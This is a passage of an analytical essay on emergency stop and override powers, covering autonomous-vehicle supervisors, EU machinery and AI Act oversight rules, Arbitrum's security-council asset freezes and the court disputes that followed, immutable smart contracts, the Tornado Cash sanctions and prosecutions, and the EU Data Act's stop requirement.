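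Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (February 2026) asked the government to let a company serve as technical supervisor. Bitkom represents more than 2,300 firms, many of which would benefit. It argues that the current rule makes one person responsible for several different jobs. Helping a confused passenger, releasing a manoeuvre and dealing with the police after a collision require different training, and a fleet that runs day and night needs shifts. Under the proposal, the company would hold the legal role and its employees would carry out the tasks, as in the British model of a licensed operator.

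It also objects to the engineering degree requirement, on the grounds that a degree does not show that someone can work safely with a particular driving system. The objection is fair. If the advantage of narrow powers is that they require less skill, requiring an engineer removes much of that advantage. Under the rule for assistants, a person without a degree may already release the same manoeuvres. The degree would be easier to justify for the investigation after a stop, when somebody has to decide whether the shuttle is fit to drive.

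Bitkom also proposes that the fleet operator be mainly responsible for day-to-day operation, because it controls where the vehicles go, who monitors them and how well it maintains them. The manufacturer would remain responsible for the product. This would help crash victims, who could claim against a firm with assets instead of an employee. But vehicle keepers in Germany are already strictly liable, so the change would matter mainly when the company running the fleet is not the keeper.

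When a named individual holds the role, the authority knows whose qualifications to check and whom to question after an accident. If a company held it, the work could be spread so widely that no particular person was responsible for the vehicle that crashed. Malta registers the firm and requires it to name the person who will do the work. That solution would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements. So far the request has not succeeded, and the text that the Bundesministerium der Justiz published after an amending law of 12 May 2026 still requires a natural person.

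### Self-driving machinery

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 gives the human supervisor an even narrower role with "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Examples include driverless tractors, quarry trucks and warehouse vehicles. Where relevant, the manufacturer must build in a "supervisory function" that lets someone receive information from the machine remotely and give it limited orders.

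The Regulation allows the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands must work only when she can see the area where the machine travels and works, directly or through a camera, and when its protective devices are operating. A farmer in his kitchen could therefore stop or restart a tractor only if he could see the field through a window or a camera. Before restarting it, he could check that no child had walked up to the tractor.

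The machine must give the supervisor a full and accurate picture of its movements and alert her to present or imminent dangers that need her attention. It must not run unless the supervisory function is active. As in Germany, the supervisor does not have to monitor the machine permanently. The German supervisor can also approve an exception to the traffic rules, but that power would be of little use for a tractor in a field.

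The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to build the function but leaves the supervisor's training and any deadline for responding mainly to workplace safety law. A manufacturer could therefore comply by providing a well-designed alert, even if nobody is carrying the phone that receives it.

### Oversight of high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer can understand what it can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

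Under Article 14, the supervisor must be able to decide against using the system in a particular case, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a recruiter overseeing software that ranks job applicants could put a rejected candidate back on the shortlist. She must also be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. Recruitment software is easy to halt safely because the applications can wait until someone reads them.

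The Machinery Regulation limits what the supervisor may do, whereas Article 14 sets a minimum. Article 14 does not prevent an employer from also letting the recruiter change the ranking criteria. It does not require this either, so a provider could comply with a product whose users can reject its results but cannot adjust how it produces them.

The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

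Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The duty to stop therefore falls on the organisation, which may or may not pass it to the overseer by contract.

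This partly answers Perez's complaint that the AI Act does not settle who may order a stop, because the deployer must give somebody authority. It remains unclear how much authority is enough. The recruiter might be free to halt the software as soon as she suspects a fault, or she might need her manager's signature first. A company under pressure to fill posts quickly has a reason to require the signature, and the Act expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

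Many systems fall outside these articles. The AI Act largely leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval rules, so a driverless shuttle is not directly subject to Article 14. The home insurer's claims software is probably outside them too, because the only insurance uses on the Act's high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. If so, the employee with the only login could not rely on Article 26.

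The duties have also not started yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 96 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, but it does not specifically mention Article 26. The guidelines could clarify what counts as an adequate stop control, but they do not bind the courts.

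The Act does not settle what an overseer might personally have to pay. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. This fine does not apply to an employee who oversees a system, because she is not a deployer. But a self-employed recruiter who uses such software in her work is a deployer, and she may also oversee it herself.

The Act neither gives an injured person a claim for compensation against the overseer nor protects the overseer from one. National negligence and employment law would decide both matters, and the answers could differ between member states. For example, a rejected job applicant might argue that the recruiter had the power to override the ranking and should have used it. The recruiter might reply that she had 400 applications to check in an afternoon. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers "support",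 which would help her case, since a deployer that gave her too little time may itself have broken the law.

### Faults that a supervisor cannot repair

The weakness of the narrow role is that stopping a system does not fix its fault. If a software error makes a shuttle brake for shadows, the supervisor can release it each time, but it will brake again at the next shadow. She can also take it out of service, which leaves the passengers without a shuttle. She may know exactly what is wrong, perhaps because she has the engineering degree the law requires, and still have no way to correct it.

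Defenders of the role reply that repair belongs to the manufacturer, which has the source code, the test scenarios and reports from other vehicles of the same model. A supervisor who changed a braking threshold to deal with one row of trees might make the shuttle slower to brake for a pedestrian, and the other shuttles would keep the original fault. The AI Act supports this division. It requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system, and a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations.

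Manufacturers cannot always repair a vehicle quickly either. Under § 4(5) of the German ordinance, changes to a vehicle that already has its permit need the KBA's approval before use. If an unauthorised change means the vehicle no longer meets the conditions of its permit, the KBA must revoke the permit. Bitkom warns that applying this rule to every software update would leave vehicles idle and delay safety fixes. It proposes sorting updates by importance, so that only significant ones would need approval. A manufacturer could then correct the passenger display immediately but would still need approval for a new braking model.

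The reply is convincing for a shuttle because its passengers can take a bus while the manufacturer works on the fault. It is less convincing when people depend on the stopped system. If the insurer's supplier is closed until Monday, a supervisor who can only halt the payments has to leave claimants without money for the weekend, even though lowering one limit would have been enough. The reply also assumes that the manufacturer still exists and can be made to act, but a smart contract may have no such manufacturer.

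## An elected council with emergency powers, as in blockchain networks

Some blockchain networks let holders of the network's token elect a security council, whose members can change the network immediately if enough of them sign. The council needs the power to make changes because the network may have no manufacturer to repair it. A driverless shuttle's supervisor only needs to be able to stop it, because its manufacturer does the repairs.

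A council is meant to be more reliable than a lone administrator and faster than a vote of all token holders. A lone administrator might take a bribe, lose the key or miss an alert. A vote is harder to corrupt but takes weeks, and a thief can empty a contract in minutes. A council that needs nine signatures from twelve members can act even if three are unreachable, while a dishonest member would have to recruit eight others. Voters can also refuse to re-elect anyone who misuses the power. Malta's administrator, by contrast, may be an employee of the firm that runs the software and is not accountable to users.

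With a high threshold, any four members who refuse or cannot be found will block a rescue. A lower threshold would make rescues easier, but a thief would have fewer keys to steal.

### How Arbitrum's council works

The council with the most revealing record belongs to Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions cheaply and relies on Ethereum, a larger blockchain, to secure them. Holders of its token, ARB, form the Arbitrum DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a body whose members govern software by voting with tokens, so large holders have more votes than small ones.

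Under Arbitrum's 2023 constitution, token holders elect twelve council members in two groups of six, so half the council stays in office through each election. No more than three members should come from one organisation. The DAO can remove a member if at least 10 per cent of eligible tokens vote and five-sixths of the votes favour removal. Nine council members can also remove a colleague. Both routes punish misconduct after it has happened, and the second is unlikely to work against a majority of the council acting together.

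Changes to the core software normally follow a deliberately slow procedure, beginning with a week of discussion and a week-long trial vote. After a three-day pause, the binding vote runs for 14 days, or 16 if it reaches the minimum turnout late. An approved change then waits eight days on Arbitrum One, takes about a week to reach Ethereum as a confirmed message, and waits three more days there. Goverland, a site that tracks such votes, estimates the total at about 49 days. L2BEAT, which monitors the contracts of networks like Arbitrum, counts 17 days and 8 hours of compulsory delay after the vote.

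In an emergency, nine council signatures replace all of this and the change takes effect at once. The constitution reserves this power for a "true security emergency" and requires the council to publish a report afterwards explaining what it did and why. Collecting the signatures also takes time, and Arbitrum's *BoLD upgrade playbook for multisig and security council chains* plans for routine upgrades in which they take days to arrive. At the home insurer's loss of 25,000 euros an hour, a 49-day vote would cost 29.4 million euros and a three-day wait for signatures 1.8 million. The employee with the login could still act faster than the council.

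### The freeze of April 2026

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token meant to be backed by deposits of ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. On 18 April 2026, hackers exploited its bridge, the software that moves the token between blockchains, and took rsETH worth about $292 million. They pledged the rsETH as collateral on Aave, the largest lending application, and borrowed assets that were easier to sell, according to DL News' *Aave secures emergency hearing to void ‘catastrophic’ restraining order*. Some of the borrowed ether was at an address on Arbitrum One.

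Moving ether normally requires a signature from the owner's key, which the council did not have. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's post on the DAO's forum, explains how it transferred the ether without it. Messages from Ethereum enter Arbitrum One through a contract called the Inbox. The council replaced the Inbox's code with a version containing one extra function, which could send a message in someone else's name. It then sent a message that appeared to come from the thief's address, transferring about 30,766 ETH, worth some $71 million, to a holding address, and restored the original code. The steps formed a single operation, so either all of them would take effect or none would.

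The council rewrote core code to move the contents of one account. That is closer to the strongest power an administrator can hold than to a freeze, which is what the press called it. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written news report based on a technical analysis of the method, adds that anyone who later inspects the Inbox's current code will find nothing unusual. The temporary change appears only in the network's event logs, so most users would depend on the council to tell them about it.

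The council's post dates the action to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, but the news site Unchained gives 20 April. A time zone mix-up may explain the difference, because 11:26 p.m. on 20 April in New York was already 21 April in Universal Time, which blockchain records use.

On either date, the council acted more than two days after the theft. It saved about a quarter of the sum taken, and only because the thief had left that ether where the council could reach it. A general vote would almost certainly have saved none of it. Replying to the council's post, Robby Greenfield compared the council's action with Aave's response to the same theft. He wrote that Aave's voters could not adjust its lending limits fast enough, although the application had about $8 billion exposed.

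### A power with no written limits

Greenfield supported the freeze but objected to the power it had revealed, which let nine people impersonate any address on the network and was not limited to recovering stolen money. Another commenter complained that the council had no published criteria for using the power and had not disclosed whether outside authorities were involved. Several members asked for a policy on who could request an emergency action, what would justify one and what the council must report.

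The constitution gives a general criterion, a security emergency, and its example is a critical vulnerability in a chain that the DAO governs. In April, however, Arbitrum One was working as designed, and the fault was in another organisation's bridge. If a theft from any application counts as an emergency, the council has to decide which thefts are large enough, and whether it should also act on a disputed debt or a police request.

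One reply in *Security Council Emergency Action* defended the arrangement on the grounds that the council had acted within a narrow scope and left the release of the ether to the DAO. The council did use its power with restraint, but that power is still broad. Anyone who can replace the Inbox's code can write any function into it, so a limit written into that code would not bind them.

The DAO could give the council only the power to pause the network and send every code change through the timelock. Thieves could then do little during a pause, but honest users would be blocked too, and the council could not quickly repair a bug in the network itself. The DAO could avoid these problems by letting the council keep its broad power and publishing strict criteria for its use. Those criteria would have to be enforced through elections, reputation and the threat of lawsuits, which all operate after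 the council has acted.

In May, a delegate (someone who votes with tokens on behalf of others) was still asking for a standing policy on assets the council had frozen. The council used the override again in October.

### The claim by North Korea's creditors

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP* asked the DAO to release the ether to a joint recovery effort for holders of rsETH. A trial vote opened on 30 April with 99 per cent support. The next evening, lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO".

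Their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, pasted the text of the notice into *[Constitutional] AIP*, the forum thread about the release. The notice lists three American judgments, from 2010, 2015 and 2016, totaling more than 877 million dollars before interest. Two of the creditors, Han Kim and Yong Kim, are relatives of a minister whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000. The notice relies on a New York rule that lets a creditor forbid anyone holding a debtor's property from transferring it. Anyone who disobeys can be punished for contempt of court. Under the same rule, creditors must pay for any damage if the property turns out to belong to someone else.

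The creditors argued that North Korea had an interest in the ether, because investigators had publicly attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and that the DAO now held it. Unchained observed that the freeze itself had brought the ether within reach of American courts. Before the freeze, only the thief had a working key, so the creditors had nobody to serve with legal papers who was likely to comply.

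The second step could apply to more than the holding address. The council can move any balance on Arbitrum One, including those it has never touched. If a court treated that ability as possession, creditors could send the DAO notices about accounts the council had never considered freezing.

Aave LLC, an American company belonging to Aave Labs, asked the court to cancel the notice. It argued that a thief does not come to own stolen property, that its users were the rightful owners, and that the creditors' evidence about the thief consisted of internet posts. It also warned that nobody would stop a thief again if doing so led to a lawsuit. The last argument is strong as policy but does not settle who owns the ether. The creditors could answer that they too were victims of North Korea and had waited more than a decade for payment.

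The two sides also disagreed about the DAO's legal status. The creditors' lawyers told the court that judges had held similar DAOs to be general partnerships, whose partners can each be personally liable for all the partnership's debts. Aave LLC called this "flatly false" and said that neither case they cited had held this, according to yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* warned that moving the ether too soon could expose members to unlimited personal liability, and doubted that a promise of indemnity from Aave Labs would protect them.

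Judge Margaret Garnett heard both sides on 6 May and issued an order two days later. It allowed the DAO to vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC and declared that nobody who started, voted on or took part in the transfer would breach the notice. The restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so Aave LLC could hold it but not spend it. The judge left every other question for later, including Aave LLC's request that the creditors post a bond of at least 300 million dollars, according to yyctrader, in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*.

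The order changed who would control the money. The original plan would have sent it to a multisig wallet with signers from four organisations, three of whom had to agree. The amended proposal by Aave Labs and colleagues named a wallet controlled by Aave LLC alone. The company would answer to the court, which would be awkward for an association of token holders to do. The recovery group planned to borrow replacement funds so that affected users would not have to wait for the judgment.

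The DAO's slow procedure was useful here because it gave people time to check the code. In *[Constitutional] AIP*, one delegate noticed that the code would transfer slightly less ether than the account held. Others worked out that the remaining 0.05 ETH, about a hundred dollars, was for the transaction fee. The discrepancy was harmless, but the same check could have caught a wrong recipient. Token holders had no comparable chance to inspect the April code, which Arbitrum contributors prepared and the council verified before signing.

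L2BEAT's governance team voted for the transfer and denied that the court had compelled the DAO to make it. This is formally right, because the DAO could have left the ether where it was. But its original plan would have breached the notice, and the judge had approved only one destination. The court left the central question, whether the creditors could take the ether, for a later decision.

A related ruling shows that the creditors' strategy can get past its early stages. Patti (2026) reported in *9/11 Families Cleared To Pursue Iran-Linked Crypto Assets* that in July a New York federal court let families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 pursue 344 million dollars in frozen Tether tokens. American sanctions authorities had linked those tokens to Iran. The result may be different for the ether on Arbitrum, because it came from a recent theft and the victims want it back.

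### The second freeze

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about 6.3 billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. At 00:08 Universal Time on 30 October, Arbitrum's council moved 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB from an address linked to the theft, using the same override as in April. It acted much faster this time, perhaps because it already had a tested method. The tokens it moved were worth about 31 million dollars at early November prices, or 0.5 per cent of the loss.

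The ARB tokens also carried voting rights. The DAO's later vote on returning the assets required a minimum turnout of 150 million ARB, and the thief had held about half that number. A hacker who kept that many tokens could try to influence decisions about the network, including the election of the council.

Binance asked the DAO on 5 November to return the assets. According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, its proposal deals in advance with several problems that the April case exposed. Nobody may deliver the assets while a court order forbids it. Binance must keep them separate until the legal proceedings end, and must surrender them or their value if a court awards them to someone else. It must also cover the legal costs and liabilities of council members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum. This indemnity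 has no financial limit or expiry date, but it excludes fraud and wilful misconduct.

This puts the cost of a rescue on the party that benefits from it, and Binance can afford to pay. The same promise from a victim with less money might be worth very little. An indemnity agreed after the event also gives council members no assurance when they are deciding whether to sign. The proposal's terms apply only to this case, so they do not meet the request for a standing policy.

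The vote passed the minimum turnout on 2 December, with 160.6 million ARB in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days, so the assets could not move before 22 December. Arbitrum issued ten billion tokens at launch, so holders of about 1.6 per cent of that number were enough to meet the minimum turnout.

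A court had meanwhile intervened again. On 18 November, a judge in Abu Dhabi granted a request from the company that operates Binance's wallets and barred named firms from unfreezing stolen assets without the court's permission. According to Coin Insider, the injunction identifies the Arbitrum Foundation as one of the holders of such assets. The firms might also receive American orders about the same theft, and a key-holder could otherwise be punished in one country for obeying a court in another. The injunction therefore gives valid American orders priority in any conflict, as VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* reports.

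### When a court orders key-holders to act

The American and Abu Dhabi courts restricted what people could do with assets that they or others had already frozen. In 2023, an English court ordered key-holders to carry out the intervention itself. A thief had taken about 320 million dollars' worth of ether from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, in February 2022. The thief later put some of the proceeds into lending accounts managed through Oasis, an application with an automatic trading feature. The thief switched on that feature, which gave Oasis's contracts permission to operate the accounts, and a multisig could upgrade those contracts.

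On 16 February 2023, white-hat hackers showed the company behind Oasis that its own key-holders could reach the assets. Five days later, the High Court of England and Wales ordered the company to take all necessary steps to retrieve them. The key-holders did so using the multisig and passed the assets to a court-authorised third party. Oasis said the retrieval was possible only because of a previously unknown vulnerability in the design of the multisig's access.

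The company had not advertised this power and, by its own account, had not known it existed. In January it could have told a judge in good faith that it had no way to help. Once somebody demonstrated the method, it could no longer truthfully say that. A team that describes its software as beyond its control may therefore be wrong about its own legal position, particularly if it has kept a key for upgrades.

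The English procedure also had the advantage that a judge considered the claim before anyone moved the assets, whereas Arbitrum's council acted first and a court examined the consequences two weeks later. Going to court first caused a delay of several days, which was tolerable only because the thief did not withdraw the assets in the meantime.

A court can order people who are able to intervene to do so, or forbid them from doing so. Dividing the keys among twelve people makes an order to intervene harder to enforce, because a court would have to bind at least nine of them or persuade the DAO to vote. An order not to intervene is easier to enforce, because binding four members leaves only eight who can sign, one fewer than required. Publishing the members' names lets voters hold them to account, but also helps a claimant's lawyers identify whom to serve.

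## Software that nobody can change

The company behind Oasis could obey the English court because its key-holders could upgrade its contracts. If its developers had destroyed those keys before the theft, an order to retrieve the money would have been useless. Supporters of immutable software want such orders to be useless. They argue that users can rely on a rule only if nobody can change it, and that if no keys exist, thieves can't steal them and nobody can be bribed or compelled to use them.

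### A promise that nobody can break

Suppose a coffee importer agrees to pay a rival $500,000 in digital tokens for a web name that the rival has registered on the same blockchain, and neither is willing to deliver first. They use an escrow program that holds both deposits, swaps them as soon as both have arrived, and after 30 days returns any deposit it hasn't swapped. If nobody can alter the program, each importer can pay a programmer to read it and then doesn't have to trust the other.

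If a respected lawyer holds a key that can redirect the deposits in an emergency, each importer has to consider whether the other might bribe her, whether a thief might copy the key, and whether a court or government might order her to use it. These risks remain even if she never uses the key. She also becomes a target for threats if people know she controls the money.

Economists call a promise a credible commitment if the person who made it cannot break it, or would lose by doing so. The lawyer's promise depends on the second condition. If she misused the key, she would lose her career and perhaps her liberty. That loss stays much the same however much money the program holds, but the amount she could steal grows with the deposits. She might be tempted by 500 million dollars even if she would never be tempted by 500,000. A multisig increases the amount of money needed to corrupt the signers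 but doesn't remove the problem, because nine signers who stole 900 million dollars would have 100 million each.

If nobody can change a program, its mistakes are permanent. Supporters of immutability answer that developers should keep such programs small, test them thoroughly, and publish any improved version as a separate program that users can choose to switch to. Uniswap, an application for exchanging tokens, has released several versions this way and left the old ones running. But users who miss the announcement stay with the old version, and a thief who finds a flaw first can steal the funds it holds. Immutability also prevents some thefts, so whether it reduces losses overall depends on how often each kind of loss happens and how large it is.

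The commitment is also limited to the program itself. If the buyer pays in Tether's tokens, Tether can freeze them while they are in escrow. If the program runs on Arbitrum One, nine council members can move either deposit. The importers therefore have to check everything the program relies on, including its blockchain.

### The DAO and the split in Ethereum

In 2016, Ethereum's users learned how hard it was to change that bottom layer. The DAO, the investment fund that a thief drained that year, was designed for its members to vote on what to finance. In April and May it collected about 12 million ether, then worth roughly 150 million dollars and about 14 per cent of all existing ether. Under its terms, the code prevailed over any description in words, the reverse of Malta's later rule.

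The flaw was in the procedure for leaving the fund, which sent a departing member's ether before reducing the member's recorded balance. On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract can trigger that contract's code. On 17 June, an attacker withdrew through a contract that requested another withdrawal each time it was paid, before The DAO had updated its records. The fund paid out the same share repeatedly and lost about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly 60 million dollars.

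The fund's rules kept the stolen ether in an offshoot of The DAO for several weeks, which gave people time to argue about what to do. Some wanted to do nothing, because the investors had agreed to be bound by the code and the code had permitted the withdrawals. Developers first proposed a soft fork, in which miners, whose computers then added entries to the ledger, would refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. They dropped the idea after researchers noticed that an attacker could overload miners with transactions that took work to check and paid no fee. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether into safekeeping.

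The other option was a hard fork, a change to the network's rules that applies only on computers whose owners install it. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87 per cent of the votes supported one, although holders of only about 5 per cent of all ether took part. On 20 July, the new software moved some 12 million ether to a contract that only refunded investors. The change left earlier entries in the ledger, where anyone can still look up the theft, but it overrode the balances those entries had produced, which no existing rule allowed.

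Most miners and exchanges adopted the change. A minority kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger became a separate network, Ethereum Classic. People who had owned ether before the split owned the same amount on both networks afterward, but the thief kept the stolen money only on Ethereum Classic.

Nobody altered The DAO's code, but the people who ran the network overruled its result once enough of them wanted to. Defenders of immutability can reply that this took weeks of public argument and the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom could refuse and carry on with the old ledger. A thief could not have gained the same power by copying a key from one laptop. The claim that nobody could change the outcome was therefore false, although no small group could have changed it.

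A later case suggests that enough people will rarely agree to such a change. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed a shared contract on which hundreds of Parity wallets depended, locking up about 514,000 ether. This was worth more than twice as many dollars as The DAO's attacker had taken, but it was only about half a per cent of all ether. A proposal to restore the wallets lost an informal vote the following year, and the network never adopted it. The share of users who stood to lose probably mattered more than the merits of their claim. That makes immutability quite dependable for two coffee importers, but less so for a fund in which a large part of the community has invested.

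### Sanctions on software without an owner

Most of the law on software whose developers have actually given up control comes from court cases about one application, Tornado Cash, which hides the connection between the sender and the recipient of a payment. Users deposit a standard amount, such as 1 or 100 ether, in a shared pool. They later withdraw the same amount to a new address by providing a mathematical proof that they made one of the deposits. The proof does not reveal which one. In 2020, the developers permanently gave up their power to change the pools.

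The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. American authorities claimed that criminals had laundered more than 7 billion dollars through it since 2019, much of it for the Lazarus Group. The sanctions barred Americans from any dealings with the application, and six of its users sued, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024).

The users lost in the district court but won on appeal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit considered a statute that lets the government block foreign "property". The judges reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that an owner can keep other people out. Because the developers had removed everyone's control over the pools, nobody could keep anyone out, including the North Korean hackers the sanctions targeted.

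The Treasury defined property more widely, to include contracts and services. The judges did not have to defer to this definition, because the Supreme Court had recently ended the practice of favouring an agency's reading of an unclear statute, as Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* discusses. They found that the pools were not property even under the Treasury's definition. According to BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024), they held that an immutable smart contract is neither a contract nor a service. A legal contract needs at least two parties, and the pools had no second party.

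The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The precedent binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but judges elsewhere may disagree. It also covers only software beyond anyone's control. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks and probably could not rely on the precedent. Arbitrum's council would struggle to argue that nobody can exclude anyone.

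This gives developers an incentive to destroy every key, which may avoid sanctions, rather than keep an emergency pause that protects users but may expose the software to them. The judges acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable software outside the sanctions law had disadvantages, but said that amending the statute was up to Congress.

### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

Even if nobody owns a piece of software, prosecutors can charge the people who wrote it, as they did in two countries over Tornado Cash. Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian developer living in Amsterdam, in August 2022. He told the court that he had meant to give people privacy, that users were responsible for any abuse, and that he could not have prevented it because the smart contracts ran by themselves.

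Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that in May 2024 the court convicted Alexey Pertsev of laundering 2.2 billion dollars and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. The judges did not dispute that he was unable to intervene. They held that Tornado Cash worked as he and his colleagues had designed it, so they were responsible for its operation, and that he should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one. They also rejected the idea that criminals had misused a neutral tool, and Judge Henrieke Slaar called Tornado Cash "by its nature and design, a tool intended for criminals".

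Pertsev appealed his conviction. In February 2025, a court released him with an electronic tag so that he could prepare the appeal, which was apparently still pending in April 2026. Until a higher court rules, the conviction is weak authority for a general rule about immutable software.

American prosecutors charged Roman Storm, another of the founders, with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions, and to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted him of the licensing charge but could not agree on the other two. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that the jury deliberated for five days. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the two undecided charges together carry up to 40.

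CryptoPotato's *DOJ Pushes for Retrial of Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm* quotes Storm as saying he is facing prison over "a protocol I don't control". His lawyers asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, citing a Supreme Court decision about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. They argued that knowing about misuse does not prove intent to help with it. The prosecutors replied that Storm had done much more than write code. They said he had deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees, while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it.

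At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Failla asked the prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime in itself, and he said no. When she asked about maintaining it, he suggested that it could be. She was openly sceptical, but warned both sides not to read much into her questions. The conviction then still depended on her ruling, and prosecutors had asked to retry the other two charges in October 2026.

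The US Justice Department has not been consistent either. Matthew Galeotti, one of its senior officials, said after the verdict that writing code without bad intent was not a crime. He added that the department would approve no new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that only automates transactions between its users, but the New York prosecutors continued.

### Is giving up control a defence?

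Developers who say they are not at fault for software they cannot change rely on an old principle, that nobody is at fault for failing to do the impossible. When the Lazarus Group deposited stolen ether, no Tornado Cash developer could have stopped the pool from accepting it. A locksmith who sells a safe without keeping a master key is not normally an accomplice of a thief who hides jewels in it. Many depositors also had lawful reasons for privacy, such as hiding their savings from anyone who knew the address that received their salary.

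The Dutch judges focused on the developers' earlier decision to give up their ability to intervene. Law and common sense often trace blame back in this way. For instance, a driver who was too drunk to brake is still to blame because he was sober when he started drinking. On this view, a developer who foresees that criminals will use a tool and then gives up the only means of stopping them is not excused by being unable to intervene later.

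The comparison with the driver is only partly fair, because destroying a key, unlike getting drunk before driving, has benefits that need to be weighed. It protects honest users from theft by the developers, and the two importers would insist on it. A court that treats the choice as culpable should therefore ask what the developer knew when he made it, and whether a more limited power would have given users nearly the same protection. The Tornado Cash developers gave up control of the pools in 2020, before hackers stole hundreds of millions of dollars from the Ronin network in 2022, the theft at the centre of the American case.

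The developers' actions after 2020 are easier to judge, because the pools were only one part of the service. Most people reached the pools through a website, which the developers could change at any time. In April 2022, they made the site reject addresses under American sanctions. People could still contact the pools directly, but the change showed that the developers still had some influence over who used the service. The fact that the pools were immutable does not excuse the developers' decisions about the website or fees.

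So giving up control is a good defence for a developer charged with failing to stop a particular transaction, but not for one charged over the parts he still ran. The difficult case is a developer who publishes an immutable program, earns nothing from it and never touches it again. Under the Dutch reasoning, he could be held responsible if the program's design favours criminals, but the American prosecutor conceded that creating such a program is not a crime.

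### The stop function in the EU Data Act

In a criminal trial, developers learn what they should have built only after they have released their software. The European Union tried to set requirements in advance. Article 36 of its Data Act, the 2023 law on access to data from connected products and related services, requires certain smart contracts to include a way to stop them. The article has applied since 12 September 2025.

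The article covers smart contracts that carry out an agreement to make data available. For example, a farmer might sell soil readings from his tractor to a seed company, using a smart contract that releases each day's readings when the payment arrives. The article does not cover the importers' escrow program or Tornado Cash, because neither carries out a data-sharing agreement. The duties fall on the vendor of the application or, if there is no vendor, on anyone who deploys such contracts for others as a business.

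The central requirement is "safe termination and interruption". There must be a mechanism to stop transactions from continuing to execute, and the contract must contain internal functions that can reset or stop it, in particular to prevent accidental executions. Somebody could then cut off the soil readings if they started going to the wrong company. The contract must also resist errors and manipulation, control access strictly, match the terms of the agreement, and allow its code and records to be archived after a shutdown.

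The vendor has to assess whether the contract complies and sign a declaration. Signing makes the vendor responsible for compliance, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. But the article does not specify who should be able to stop the contract, or when they must. A vendor could comply even if the only person with the key to the stop function is on holiday. Perez's complaint about the AI Act applies here too.

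Before the law was final, organisations linked to the Stellar, Polygon, NEAR and Cardano networks signed an open letter against the rule. CoinDesk (2023) described the concern that open blockchains have no central party who could comply. The European Commission replied that the requirements were general, would not end existing smart contracts and should cause vendors few problems.

The Commission had largely adopted the industry's position by November 2025, when its Digital Omnibus proposed deleting Article 36. The Commission argued that the article used unclear terms such as "robustness", that no harmonised standards existed to explain them, and that a compulsory stop might be incompatible with blockchains "built on immutable ledgers". Member states had also told it that they lacked the expertise to enforce the rule. In a policy paper, the German business school Frankfurt School (2026) agreed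 that the provision was impracticable and supported deleting it.

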